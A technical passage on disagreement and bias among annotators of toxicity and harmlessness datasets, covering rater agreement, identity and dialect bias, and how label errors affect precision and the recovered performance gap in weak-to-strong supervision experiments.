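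The experts' ratings are more informative about why people disagree. Six people with at least five years of experience on subjective labeling tasks and four people with one year rated the same 50 comments. The more experienced group had an alpha of 0.27 on toxicity and 0.59 on profanity, and the less experienced group had 0.40 and 0.81. Both groups could evidently read carefully and apply a definition when judging whether a comment contained swearing, so carelessness probably doesn't explain their disagreement about toxicity. The 50 comments were chosen to cover different levels of disagreement, so these alphas don't describe Civil Comments as a whole.

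Dutta and colleagues also measured how well one crowd reproduces another's judgments. They took the chance-corrected agreement between raters from two different pools and divided it by the typical agreement inside the pools:

normalized agreement = agreement between pools ÷ √(alpha of pool 1 × alpha of pool 2)

The ratio is 1 when people from different pools agree as well as people from the same pool. It was 0.117 / √(0.136 × 0.240) = 0.65 between the original raters and the new general-population pool. It was 0.80 to 0.84 among the three new pools, even though one consisted of LGBTQ raters and another of African American raters, and both of these groups found the comments more toxic on the whole. Collecting the votes again under somewhat different conditions changed the judgments more than changing who the raters were.

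Annotators can agree closely on hate speech. In *#MeTooMA* (2019), annotators of tweets about the #MeToo movement reached an alpha of 0.78 on hate speech, the lowest of all their labeling tasks, and 0.92 on whether a tweet was relevant. A low alpha in one study therefore applies to its particular texts, question and rater pool, not to hate speech labeling in general.

### From single votes to vote shares

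Low agreement between individual raters doesn't have to mean that the share of toxic votes is unreliable, because much of the noise cancels out in an average. The Spearman–Brown formula, from psychological testing, estimates how closely the average of k raters would match the average of another k raters from the same pool:

R = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

The German survey provides a check on the formula. With about 28 people per group and an alpha between 0.18 and 0.29, the formula predicts a correlation of 0.86 to 0.92 between the two groups' vote shares. Ross and colleagues measured 0.895. Although people disagreed a lot about each tweet, the two separate groups ranked the tweets in nearly the same order.

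Ten raters with an alpha of 0.45, as on Wikipedia, give an R of 0.89. Four raters with an alpha of 0.136, as in the original Civil Comments votes, give only 0.39. The formula measures whether a second group would repeat the result, so R can be high even when raters make the same mistakes because they all skim for swear words.

Four raters per comment is a realistic number for Civil Comments. Arhin and colleagues found that two thirds of its comments had only four, although the documentation gives ten as standard. The most raters on any comment was 4,936. The counts below are theirs, regrouped.

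| Raters per comment | Comments | Labeled toxic |
|---|---|---|
| 3–4 | 1,185,465 | 0.3% |
| 5–10 | 542,226 | 11.4% |
| 11–50 | 7,207 | 38.6% |
| 51–100 | 68,645 | 75.1% |
| More than 100 | 1,331 | 57.9% |

Comments with more raters were much more likely to be toxic. The builders probably requested extra ratings for comments that looked toxic, and the few comments with thousands of raters may have been test questions that every worker had to answer. Because the number of raters varies, a toxicity value of 0.25 can mean one vote out of four or twenty out of eighty.

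Arhin and colleagues give an example of the distortion. If one of three raters calls a comment toxic, its toxic share is 0.33. If 100 of 1,000 raters call another comment toxic, its share is 0.10. The first comment looks three times as toxic, but with only three raters, the 95% confidence interval for the share in the whole rater pool runs from about 1% to 91%. The second share is accurate to within about two percentage points.

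The number of raters also affects the yes-or-no label. A comment that 45% of the rater pool finds toxic would be labeled toxic 61% of the time with four randomly chosen raters, but only 26% of the time with sixty. In Civil Comments the number of raters seems to have depended on the early votes, so the real probabilities will differ, but the label still depends partly on how many people rated the comment.

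Keeping only comments with more than 50 raters would make the shares more precise, but it would also raise the proportion of toxic comments from 7% to about 75%. DICES, a collection of chatbot conversations rated for safety, avoids this problem because dozens of people rated every conversation. Users can therefore distinguish conversations that divide the raters from ones that a few raters misread.

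Disagreement is easier to compare with model scores when it is in the same units. Wulczyn and colleagues did this by randomly splitting each comment's raters into two groups. They pooled one group's votes into a reference label and scored the other group's pooled votes against it, as they would a model's predictions. Their classifier did about as well as three pooled crowd workers. The predicting group's score approaches the noise ceiling as the group grows, which shows how much room is left above the strong ceiling. Both groups have to come from the same pool of raters, and each comment needs enough votes for both.

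*Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (2025) adds a language model to the pool of human annotators and compares alpha with and without it. If adding the strong ceiling in the same way leaves alpha unchanged, the ceiling disagrees with the raters no more than they disagree with one another.

### Slips and interpretations

Texts that the same person labeled twice show how much of the disagreement comes from raters who answer inconsistently. Some datasets contain such texts, which a user can find by searching for duplicates under each rater's number. If there are none, the user can ask a few people to label the same texts twice, at least a week apart.

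Arhin and colleagues tried this with three members of their team and 100 posts from the Social Bias Inference Corpus, a dataset of offensive posts. On average, each person repeated their earlier label on 86% to 89% of the posts, depending on which of three questions they answered. All three people gave the same label on 64% to 67% of the posts. When three people split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three pairs still agrees, so on average two people agreed on about 76% to 78% of the posts.

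Any two of the three raters disagreed with each other on about 23% of the posts, while a single rater's labels from two different times disagreed on 11% to 14%. If the raters had held identical opinions and differed only through inconsistency, the two rates would have been about the same. Roughly half of the disagreement between raters was therefore the kind of inconsistency that each showed alone. The sample is small, and people may remember their earlier answers, which would make them look more consistent than they are.

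Repeats don't show whether a particular vote was a slip, so someone has to go back to the raters to find out. In ToxiREX, three people annotated each comment in the context of its conversation. Anyone who found it toxic also recorded what it implied, for example whether the implication was about someone's behavior or a situation, and whether that was negative or positive. The English annotators later reviewed 47 comments, corrected their own errors and sorted the remaining disagreements by cause.

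When asked what kind of claim a comment made, the three annotators gave identical answers on 38% of the comments. On another 11%, the differences came from errors that were later corrected. On 23%, they gave different answers that were all correct. For instance, one comment discussed whether an earthquake in Turkey was divine punishment for President Erdoğan's turn toward an Islamic state. One annotator recorded harm to Muslim Turks and the other two recorded bad behavior by Erdoğan or his government, and the comment implied both. On 15%, they read the comment differently but accepted each other's readings as valid. They could not reconcile their answers on the remaining 13%.

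Error therefore explained less than a fifth of the disagreements on that question. It explained nearly half of the disagreements about whether the claim was negative, neutral or positive, and less than a third on most of the eight questions.

These proportions can't be applied to toxicity votes. Schouten and colleagues reviewed only comments on which all three annotators had already agreed about toxicity, so the disagreements concern what a toxic comment implies, not whether it is toxic. The reviewers were also judging their own work, and it is easier to call a colleague's answer a valid reading than a mistake. A user can still apply their procedure to toxicity votes by picking 50 comments with split votes, showing each rater the text again along with the other answers, and asking whether they would change their vote. Raters who change their votes out of politeness will make the error rate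 look too high, so it is better to also ask for a reason.

### Harmlessness pairs without votes

None of this works on the preference pairs in HH-RLHF, because the public data give only a preferred and a rejected answer for each conversation, without individual votes. Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, audited the dataset by reading the answers. Crowd workers had tried to get harmful responses out of a model and then picked the more harmful of two answers, without being given a definition of harm. Some tried to get help with violent crimes, while others asked what the model would write in alphabet soup.

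The auditors read 4,200 conversations from the harmlessness portion, each ending with the answer that the crowd worker had preferred. Only 11.8% of these answers were acceptable, meaning the model refused or explained why the request was harmful. Another 44.5% were harmless because they were useless, for example nonsense or a repetition of the question. The remaining 43.7% were harmful, and the crowd worker had chosen them because the alternative was worse.

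The 43.7% is not an error rate, because a crowd worker who picks the less harmful of two harmful answers has followed the instructions and compared them correctly. The label becomes wrong if an experimenter creates a classification task by treating preferred answers as "safe" and rejected ones as "unsafe", since nearly half of the "safe" class would then be harmful text. A second crowd worker would probably disagree most often on pairs of two harmful answers, but nobody can check this without more votes.

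To repair the labels in HH-RLHF, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, trained a reward model on all of the dataset's human preferences and flipped the label wherever the model preferred the answer that the human had rejected. This changed 25% of the labels, and they used the result as ground truth in all their experiments.

As evidence that flipping helped, they trained one chatbot on the original labels and one on the flipped labels, and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet compare each with a baseline on about 4,000 test prompts. The chatbot trained on the original labels won 51.0% of the time and the one trained on flipped labels won 55.7%, a difference well outside sampling error. On a second dataset, of Reddit summaries, flipping 20% of the labels raised the win rate only from 59.4% to 60.2%, which is within sampling error.

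The better chatbot shows that the flipped labels were more useful for training, at least by Claude's standards, but not that a quarter of the original labels were mistakes. A reward model will disagree with labels that were slips, but also with labels that reflect a sincere minority preference or a judgment too subtle for it to learn. The 25% also covers the whole dataset, about three quarters of which concerns helpfulness, so we can infer little from it about harmlessness labels in particular. Scoring a student on the flipped labels measures how well it predicts the reward model's version of the crowd's preferences. Those labels are easier to predict than the original ones because the flipping removed the cases that were hardest for a model to fit.

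## Finding label errors that follow a pattern

Raters who all make the same mistake agree with each other, so no measure of agreement can detect a label error that follows a pattern. A dataset could have an alpha of 0.9 and still mark most harmless comments about gay people as toxic. To find such an error, someone has to suspect a particular pattern and test for it. The best-documented patterns in toxicity data involve comments that mention a minority group and comments in African American English. Labels also depend on who the raters were, though it is often unclear whether the resulting differences are mistakes.

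### Comments that mention a group

Early classifiers trained on Wikipedia comments gave the sentence "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, traced this to the training data. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. If about a tenth of the comments were toxic, as in their test set, nearly six in ten comments containing the word were toxic. The classifiers learned to treat the word as a sign of toxicity.

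This can happen even if every label is correct, because all of those toxic comments may have been real insults. Dixon and colleagues didn't check the raters' judgments. A classifier's failure on "I am a gay man" is therefore not evidence that the reference labels are bad.

To measure the problem, they wrote sentence templates with an obvious label, such as "I am a [identity] person, ask me anything" (harmless) and "I hate all [identity]" (toxic), and filled them with about 50 identity terms to get 77,000 sentences. For each term, they compared the share of harmless sentences that the classifier marked as toxic with the overall share, and added up the gaps. Then they added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles to the training data, chosen to balance the affected terms. The total gap fell by 29%, whereas adding the same number of random passages instead raised it by 5%. Performance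 on ordinary comments barely changed.

In a template test, the person who writes the sentence frames also decides the labels, so raters' mistakes can't distort the results. *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) used an even simpler version, which swaps the group named in a sentence for another. Classifiers predicted that "Some people are gay" was toxic and "Some people are straight" was not.

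Borkan and colleagues wanted a measure that also works on real comments and needs no threshold. They compute AUC, the chance that a toxic comment outscores a harmless one, on three subsets of the test data. In the table, "the group" is whichever group the user is checking, and "other comments" are those that don't mention it.

| Measure | Toxic comments from | Harmless comments from | What a low value means |
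|---|---|---|---|
| Subgroup AUC | Comments that mention the group | Comments that mention the group | The classifier can't separate abuse from harmless talk about the group |
| BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) | Other comments | Comments that mention the group | Harmless mentions of the group score as high as abuse elsewhere |
| BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) | Comments that mention the group | Other comments | Abuse that mentions the group scores as low as harmless comments elsewhere |

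On template sentences with the word "homosexual", the first version of Perspective had a subgroup AUC of 0.98 but a BPSN AUC of 0.43. It almost always scored hostile sentences about gay people above harmless ones, but more often than not it also scored the harmless ones above toxic sentences about other groups. A later version, trained with extra harmless examples, raised the BPSN AUC to 0.91. For "gay", the BPSN AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.84, but a harmless sentence with that word still scored higher than a harmless sentence about another group roughly 97% of the time.

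Borkan and colleagues found more bias on real comments than on templates, and the later version improved mainly on comments of under 100 characters. But on real comments the measures rely on the raters' labels, which they say they assume are reliable. Suppose 100 comments mention gay people and 20 of them are hostile. The raters mark those 20 as toxic along with 30 harmless ones, and a classifier learns the same pattern and gives all 50 the same high score. Its subgroup AUC is 1.0 against the raters' labels but would be 0.81 against correct labels.

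So template tests and AUC measures evaluate classifiers. They are still useful in a weak-to-strong experiment because the user can run the templates on the weak supervisor, the student and the strong ceiling. If the ceiling fails, it learned the association from the dataset, but the cause could be the labels or the choice of comments.

Separating these takes new votes. In Civil Comments, raters marked 28% of the comments that mention gay or lesbian people as toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. Some of that difference is certainly real, because people do attack gay people in comment sections. To find out how much, a user can copy a hundred of these toxic-labeled comments, change the group named in each copy, and show the originals to some new raters and the copies to others. If the copies get far fewer toxic votes, the votes depended on the group's name. Someone has to read the pairs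 first, though, because changing the group can change the meaning. A remark that plays on a stereotype stops being an insult when it names a group without that stereotype.

### Dialect

African American English is a set of dialects used by many Black Americans and some other people. Sap, Card and colleagues (2019), in *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, investigated whether raters mistake its features for abuse. For two collections of tweets labeled by crowd workers, one of about 25,000 and the other of about 100,000, they estimated from each tweet's words the probability that it was in African American English. This probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with the label "abusive" in the larger one.

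They then trained a classifier on each collection. The one trained on the smaller collection wrongly predicted "offensive" for 46% of the African American English tweets that raters had considered inoffensive, compared with 9% of such tweets in white-aligned English. Yet its accuracy was higher on the African American English tweets, 94% against 88%, so accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem. The accuracy was presumably higher because raters had labeled most of those tweets offensive and the classifier rarely predicted anything else for them.

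Those false alarms are the classifier's mistakes, since the raters had not flagged the tweets. Sap and colleagues studied raters in an experiment where five crowd workers judged each of 1,351 tweets in each of three conditions. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third saw the tweet and its author's likely race. The table gives the share of "yes" answers for tweets in African American English.

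| Information shown with the tweet | Offensive to you | Could be offensive to anyone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Estimated dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

These reductions are statistically significant, except for the 3.7-point drop from showing the dialect in the "to you" column. They show that the label on a tweet depends on what the rater knows about its author. They are weaker evidence that the original labels were wrong, because the extra instructions also told workers that certain words are harmless when Black people use them. Some workers may have changed their answers because the instructions practically told them what to answer. But many speakers do use those words harmlessly, and a rater who doesn't know this can easily misread a friendly greeting.

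How the tweets in these datasets were selected may explain part of the correlation. The smaller collection began with a search for terms from a hate speech list, so it contains many tweets with words that are slurs when some people use them and ordinary when others do. When Sap and colleagues scored 100,000 random tweets with Perspective, the correlation between dialect and toxicity score was only 0.06, compared with 0.31 and 0.45 on the two labeled collections. The dialect is also rarer among random tweets, which by itself lowers the correlation. Sap and colleagues assumed that the average tweet is equally toxic in either dialect, and acknowledged that checking this would take a deep understanding of social norms.

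Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, repeated the classifier comparison on five Twitter datasets and found the same bias in all of them. When they compared only tweets containing the same keyword, the gap usually shrank but did not disappear. So vocabulary explains some of the gap, and the rest comes from other features of the dialect or of the tweets in which it appears.

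Adding Black raters to a pool may not remove the dialect pattern. In *Annotators with Attitudes*, Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021) expected white raters to find tweets in African American English more offensive than Black raters did. The two groups gave the tweets similar ratings, both in a study with five such posts and in a larger one with 270. In the larger study, conservative raters found the posts somewhat more offensive.

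A cleaner test uses pairs of texts that say the same thing in both dialects. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) used 15 pairs of self-introductions and 20 pairs of messages, and asked 19 language models yes-or-no questions about them, including whether a message was toxic. Because the content of each pair is identical, a consistent difference in the answers must come from the dialect. A user can give such pairs to human raters, or to the language model that supplied the reference labels if there was one. Testing the model matters for harmlessness preferences too, since *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites evidence that reward models are biased against African American English.

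If writing pairs takes too long, statistical controls are an alternative. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (Resende, 2024) compared six toxicity and sentiment tools while controlling for grammar, word categories and meaning. Two of its four datasets were transcripts of spoken interviews, which should contain far less abuse than tweets collected by searching for slurs.

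The same problem affects other groups that use insults affectionately. The review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a study of tweets in which a toxicity-scoring service rated the accounts of many prominent American drag queens as more toxic than those of white nationalists.

### Who the raters were

A rater pool can also leave a pattern in the labels when nobody has misread anything. In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) collected ratings from three new pools. One pool identified as African American, one as LGBTQ, and a control pool as neither. A third of the comments mentioned African Americans, a third mentioned LGBTQ people, and the researchers drew the rest from comments not labeled as mentioning either group. Dutta and colleagues later used these ratings to measure agreement.

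In the regression, only the LGBTQ pool rated the comments as significantly more toxic than the control pool did, and its odds of giving a more toxic rating were less than 5% higher. Accounts of the study sometimes say the African American pool did too, but its difference in toxicity ratings was not statistically significant. Those raters were clearly more likely to see threats (the odds were about 40% higher) but slightly less likely to see insults.

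Pools whose ratings differ little on average can still differ a lot on particular comments. On about 12% of the comments, a specialized pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on the four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned identities, compared with about half of those on which the pools agreed exactly. The differences went in both directions, but on the comments with these large differences, the control raters called more comments toxic than the African American raters did (7.2% against 4.5%) and more than the LGBTQ raters did (6.6% against 5.3%).

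Some of these gaps are due to chance. The control pool had an alpha of about 0.24, so the Spearman–Brown formula predicts a correlation of only 0.61 between the averages of two sets of five raters from the same pool. To test whether the groups differ, a user can randomly shuffle the raters' group labels a thousand times and recompute the gap each time. If the real gap isn't larger than nearly all of the shuffled ones, a random split of the raters could have produced it.

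Chance is a poor explanation for the most extreme disagreements. Four of the five control raters marked "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" as toxic, and none of the LGBTQ raters did. All five LGBTQ raters, but none of the control raters, marked as toxic a comment that described homosexuality as a deviation from normal behavior. Goyal and colleagues chose these examples from the 100 comments with the largest disagreements, so they don't show how common such disagreement is.

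The choice of pool affected which classifier looked best. Goyal and colleagues trained one model on each pool's ratings and computed its AUC on two sets of reference labels:

| Test set | LGBTQ ratings | Control ratings | African American ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| HateCheck, a set of hate speech test cases | 0.792 | 0.746 | 0.709 |
| Civil Comments, original labels | 0.869 | 0.903 | 0.914 |

The order on one test set is the reverse of the order on the other. A model can therefore score lower on Civil Comments partly because it learned from people who judge differently from the original raters. The training sets were small, so the order could change with more data.

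Raters' attitudes can predict their ratings better than the group they belong to. In 2021, Sap and colleagues had 641 Americans rate the same 15 posts and fill in questionnaires about their attitudes. For posts with anti-Black content, Black raters gave an average offensiveness of 3.85 out of 5 and white raters 3.59. Scores on a scale of racist beliefs predicted these ratings much better than race did, with a correlation of −0.51, accounting for about a quarter of the variation between people. For the posts in African American English, these scores had no significant correlation with offensiveness ratings and a correlation of only 0.09 with ratings of how racist the posts were.

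The 571 posts with six ratings each come from a second part of this study, which had 173 raters. On its anti-Black posts, Perspective's scores had a correlation of 0.29 with the ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs and 0.17 with those of people who scored low. This suggests that Perspective underrates anti-Black abuse, as the high-scoring raters do, but the difference between the correlations was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.056).

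In *When the Majority is Wrong*, Fleisig, Abebe and Klein (2023) used a model to predict how offensive individual raters would find a post, on a scale from 0 to 4. Its predictions were off by 0.88 points on average when it had only the text, and by 0.69 when it also had the raters' demographics and their answers to a survey about their online experiences. Adding only race didn't improve on the text alone (0.88), and adding only gender made the predictions worse (1.0).

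A second part of the model predicts which group a post targets, and the two parts together predict how members of that group would rate the post. The error for the group's average rating was 0.59, compared with 0.76 for a baseline that ignores who the raters are. The model could help find posts where a majority outvoted members of the targeted group. But Fleisig and colleagues did not report how often that happens, so the paper's title shouldn't be taken as evidence of its frequency.

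With five raters per comment, there is often no rater from the group the comment targets. If 13% of the raters are Black, as in the 641-person study, and each comment goes to five raters chosen at random, about half of all comments will have no Black rater. Those comments can't be used to measure how often the majority overrules Black raters. The same can happen with age. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives the example of older adults, whose views on aging can differ from those of crowd workers, who are mostly younger.

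Recent work on safety ratings finds real but modest group differences. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), women gave AI-generated images higher harm scores than men did. The gap appeared on every set of images, including those without sexual content, so the many sexual images showing women don't fully explain it.

*Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) compared group differences with differences between individuals across several safety datasets. Its base model treats each rating as

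rating = overall average + item effect + rater effect + leftover noise

where the rater effect is how much stricter or more lenient that person is than others. Adding the raters' cultural zones improved the fit significantly in all but two datasets. Yet on average it reduced the variation between raters by only about 5%, so about 95% of the lasting difference in strictness was between people whom the zones didn't tell apart. With many thousands of ratings, even a tiny effect can be statistically significant.

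This measures differences in strictness, but a cultural zone might still matter a great deal for one kind of content. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) looked for such cases in the DICES conversations. It trained a separate model on each demographic group's majority label and searched for rules that one group's model followed and the overall majority's model did not. The researchers do not claim a causal link between identity and safety values, and they warn against using the rules to predict an individual's decisions.

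If a dataset identifies its raters, a user can check what helps explain their disagreement by running the comparison in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation* (2025). It predicts each vote from the text alone, then from the text and the rater's demographics, and then from the text and a few of the rater's earlier votes. If earlier votes improve the predictions much more than demographics do, balancing the rater pool by gender or race will leave most of the disagreement in place.

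### Whose judgment is the reference

A gap between two groups of raters doesn't show which group is wrong, or whether either is. To call one group's votes errors, someone has to decide whose judgment the labels should record, and there are two serious answers to that question.

One view is that labels should apply a written policy, and that trained people should apply it in the same way to everyone. A platform or an AI company has to treat the same comment alike whoever reviews it, and critics can read a written rule and argue for changing it. *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) uses image ratings from experts who followed guidelines as one of its references, and measures how well groups of crowd workers match them. Five experts rated each item, and on average 4.09 gave the same answer, whereas the demographic groups in the crowd agreed poorly with each other. If the scale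 had only two answers, random ratings would give an average of 3.4, so the experts' agreement would be less impressive than it sounds.

A consistent policy can still be unfair, and experts can share a bias. Goyal and colleagues describe a classifier trained on experts' labels that flagged tweets in Black-aligned English as sexist nearly twice as often as tweets in white-aligned English. Bias against the dialect also turned up in datasets whose raters had worked from detailed definitions, according to the 2021 attitudes study.

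The other answer is that the people a comment targets should decide whether it is toxic. Fleisig and colleagues argue that these people bear the harm and are the most likely to recognize it, since they have heard the coded insults before. They also know when a word that sounds hostile to outsiders is friendly. This argument seems especially strong for Civil Comments, where toxic means likely to make people leave a discussion. A rater who isn't bothered by a comment about gay people has learned little about whether it would make gay readers leave.

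But members of a group disagree among themselves, so giving them the decision still leaves the problem of aggregating votes, though among fewer people. Some comments also target two groups at once, or set one against the other. One minority's judgment can't stand in for another's. The model that Goyal and colleagues trained on African American ratings was better than the control model at recognizing harmless sentences with the word "Muslim", but worse for "gay" and "queer". And members of a persecuted group may not be able to identify themselves safely to whoever collects the ratings.

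The usual reference label is a majority vote of whichever crowd workers took the job. It fits neither view, because it doesn't apply a policy consistently and it gives the targeted group a say only in proportion to its share of the pool. Once evaluators have chosen one of the two views, they can decide which labels count as errors. Under the policy view, someone who knows the policy relabels a sample, and every label that departs from the policy is an error, even if a whole demographic group voted that way. Under the other view, the evaluator recruits raters from the targeted group and counts the comments on which their majority differs from the label.

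Both views lead to the same result for some comments. Hardly any policy would forbid saying that one fears for the gay members of one's family, so the control raters' "toxic" votes on that comment look like errors, probably a reaction to the word "gay". The comment calling homosexuality a deviation is harder to judge. Some platforms would allow it as an opinion and others would remove it, so a student that labels it "toxic" may be right under one policy and wrong under another. The evaluator should choose the reference before seeing any recovery score, to avoid the temptation to pick whichever one gives the better score.

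## What random label errors do to the recovered gap

Even after an evaluator has chosen whose judgment the labels should record, some of the test labels will be wrong by that standard. Suppose 15% of them are, and nothing in the texts predicts which ones. These errors lower the score of every model that does better than guessing, but on average they don't change PGR. They do make it less precise, so a PGR of 0.2 may come from a test too noisy to distinguish 0.2 from 0.5.

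### Why the ratio survives

In a yes-or-no task, a wrong label turns every model's result on that comment upside down. A model that answered correctly loses a point, and a model that answered wrongly gains one. Call a model's true accuracy a and the share of wrong labels ε. The model scores on a share a(1 − ε) of the comments because it and the label are both right, and on a further (1 − a)ε because both are wrong. Together that makes

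measured accuracy = ε + (1 − 2ε) × true accuracy

Subtracting one model's accuracy from another's removes the constant ε, so every gap between models shrinks by the factor 1 − 2ε. PGR divides one gap by another, and the factor cancels. With ε = 0.15, the example from the beginning looks like this:

| | True | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Weak supervisor | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Strong student | 0.76 | 0.682 |
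| Strong ceiling | 0.82 | 0.724 |
| Student − weak | 0.06 | 0.042 |
| Ceiling − weak | 0.12 | 0.084 |
| PGR | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The same equation applies to any imperfect scorer. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) studies language models that grade other models' answers. If the judge accepts a right answer with probability q₁ and rejects a wrong one with probability q₀, the measured accuracy is (q₀ + q₁ − 1) × true accuracy + (1 − q₀). Setting both probabilities to 1 − ε gives the formula above. Lee and colleagues estimate q₀ and q₁ from a sample that people have graded, then solve the equation for the true accuracy. This is useful to anyone who needs the accuracies themselves, but it doesn't change PGR, because the same correction applied to all three scores cancels as the errors did.

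All of this requires the label error rate to be the same whether the model is right or wrong, and the same for all three models. Suppose the scorer errs on 15% of the supervisor's and the student's answers but on 20% of the strong ceiling's, perhaps because a stronger model writes answers that are harder to grade. The measured ceiling is then 0.692 instead of 0.724, and PGR rises from 0.5 to 0.81.

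Differences of this kind occur with model judges. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) measured q₀ + q₁ − 1 separately for two models' answers to biology questions. This quantity is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. With Mistral Large as the judge, it was 0.09 for Gemma 3's answers and 0.38 for Qwen 2.5's. In one such comparison, correcting both models with one shared error rate produced a confident result that put the wrong model ahead.

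Toxicity labels that existed before the models answered are safer, since all three models are scored against the same wrong labels. The condition then fails only if a model's answers correlate with the label errors, as they do when the model has learned the raters' mistakes. Errors in the training labels are a separate problem because they change the models themselves.

### From kappa to a lost share of the gap

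Nobody knows ε directly, but agreement between raters gives an estimate. Suppose half of the comments are truly toxic, and two raters each misjudge a share ε of them independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability (1 − ε)² + ε². Chance agreement is 0.5. Putting these into the formula for Cohen's kappa gives

κ = (1 − 2ε)²

If each reference label is one person's vote, gaps therefore shrink to √κ times their true size. When two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them matches the label, whether or not the label is correct. So label errors don't change the number of comments on which the models' scores differ, or the random variation that comes from it. Because the gap shrinks but this variation doesn't, detecting the gap as reliably as before takes a test set 1/κ times as large.

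| Kappa | Implied error rate | Share of each gap that remains | Test items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 5% | 0.89 | 1.25 times as many |
| 0.49 | 15% | 0.70 | 2 times |
| 0.25 | 25% | 0.50 | 4 times |
| 0.14 | 31% | 0.37 | 7 times |

Psychologists have long used the same rule. According to *A standard for test reliability in group research*, the standardized difference between two groups shrinks in proportion to the square root of the test's reliability, and a researcher can compensate by testing more people.

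Because kappa falls when one class is rare, a published kappa for a dataset with few toxic comments can make its labels look worse in this table than they are. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives an example in which two examiners agreed on 53 of 60 eyes. Kappa was 0.18 when nearly all their answers were "yes" but 0.77 when "yes" and "no" were about equally common. The table's formula would convert these kappas to error rates of 29% and 6%.

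Raw agreement is the better starting point for unbalanced data. If raters err equally often on both classes, they agree with probability 1 − 2ε(1 − ε) however rare the toxic class is, so ε = (1 − √(2Po − 1)) / 2. With 53 agreements out of 60, ε is 6% in both cases. The assumption of equal error rates is doubtful when one class is rare, but a user can check how much the answer depends on it.

The conversion also assumes that an error is equally likely on every comment. *Clarifying the reliability paradox* instead derives a factor of sin(πκ/2) for labels that split a continuous trait in two, as a toxicity threshold arguably does. At a kappa of 0.49, this factor is 0.70, the same as √κ. At 0.25, it is 0.38 instead of 0.50, so the test set would have to be nearly seven times as large instead of four times. The table is therefore only a rough guide when agreement is low.

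The table is for labels that each come from one rater. If each label is instead the majority vote of three independent raters who each err 15% of the time, 6% of the labels are wrong and 88% of each gap remains.

### What the errors cost in precision

The standard error of PGR depends on how often the models disagree with each other. If each pair of models gives different answers on a share d of the n test items, and R is the PGR, then approximately

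standard error of PGR = √(d(1 − R + R²) / n) ÷ (measured ceiling − measured weak)

With 1,000 test comments, d = 0.25 and perfect labels, the numerator of the standard error is 0.0137 and the gap is 0.12, so the standard error is 0.11. With 15% of the labels wrong, the numerator stays at 0.0137 but the gap shrinks to 0.084, and the standard error rises to 0.16. The 95% interval around a PGR of 0.5 widens from 0.28–0.72 to 0.18–0.82. Restoring the original precision takes about 2,040 comments.

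A user can count the disagreements between student and supervisor from their predictions, without any labels. A disagreement rate of 0.25 is plausible, since Burns and colleagues found that students trained by plain finetuning often agreed with their supervisor at a rate noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. Such a student would disagree with a supervisor of accuracy 0.70 on fewer than 30% of the items.

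Suppose the measured PGR is 0.2, the kind of figure that leads people to conclude that safety tasks are hard to supervise. The interval would run from −0.04 to 0.44 with clean labels, but with 15% errors on the same test set it runs from −0.14 to 0.54. The errors haven't pushed PGR down, but they have widened the interval enough that we can't rule out that the student recovered half the gap.

The calculation relies on all three models having answered the same comments. Treating their scores as three separate samples would give a standard error of 0.21 instead of 0.16, because it ignores that many comments are easy for all three models. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) both recommend the paired calculation wherever practicable. The first also advises treating related questions as clusters. Comments under the same news article are an example,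 and ignoring the clusters would usually make the result look more precise than it is.

If the pairs of models disagree at different rates, it is easier to use the bootstrap, as Fiedler does. Each bootstrap sample has 1,000 comments drawn at random from the test set, with repeats allowed and all three models' results for each comment kept together. Computing PGR on a few thousand of these samples shows its spread.

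PGR has no sensible meaning when the strong ceiling scores below its supervisor, and the bootstrap shows how often this can happen even when the ceiling really is better. If the true gap were 0.03 instead of 0.12, it would happen in about 3% of test sets with clean labels and about 9% with 15% errors. *Improving Weak-to-Strong Generalization with Reliability-Aware Alignment* (2024) calls PGR invalid in this case and leaves the cell blank for two of its comparisons. In one of them, a Mistral supervisor scored 0.894 on a set of moral judgments and the Llama 3 ceiling scored 0.865.

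PGR can change a lot when the gap between supervisor and ceiling is small. In one experiment by Shi and colleagues, the supervisor solved 11.4% of the math problems and the ceiling 19.6%. As they varied the threshold for filtering out uncertain questions, the student's accuracy ranged from 12.0% to 21.2% and PGR from 0.07 to 1.20. One problem out of 500 changes PGR by more than 0.02. The thresholds of 60% and 70% gave PGRs of 0.54 and 0.61, a difference of three problems.

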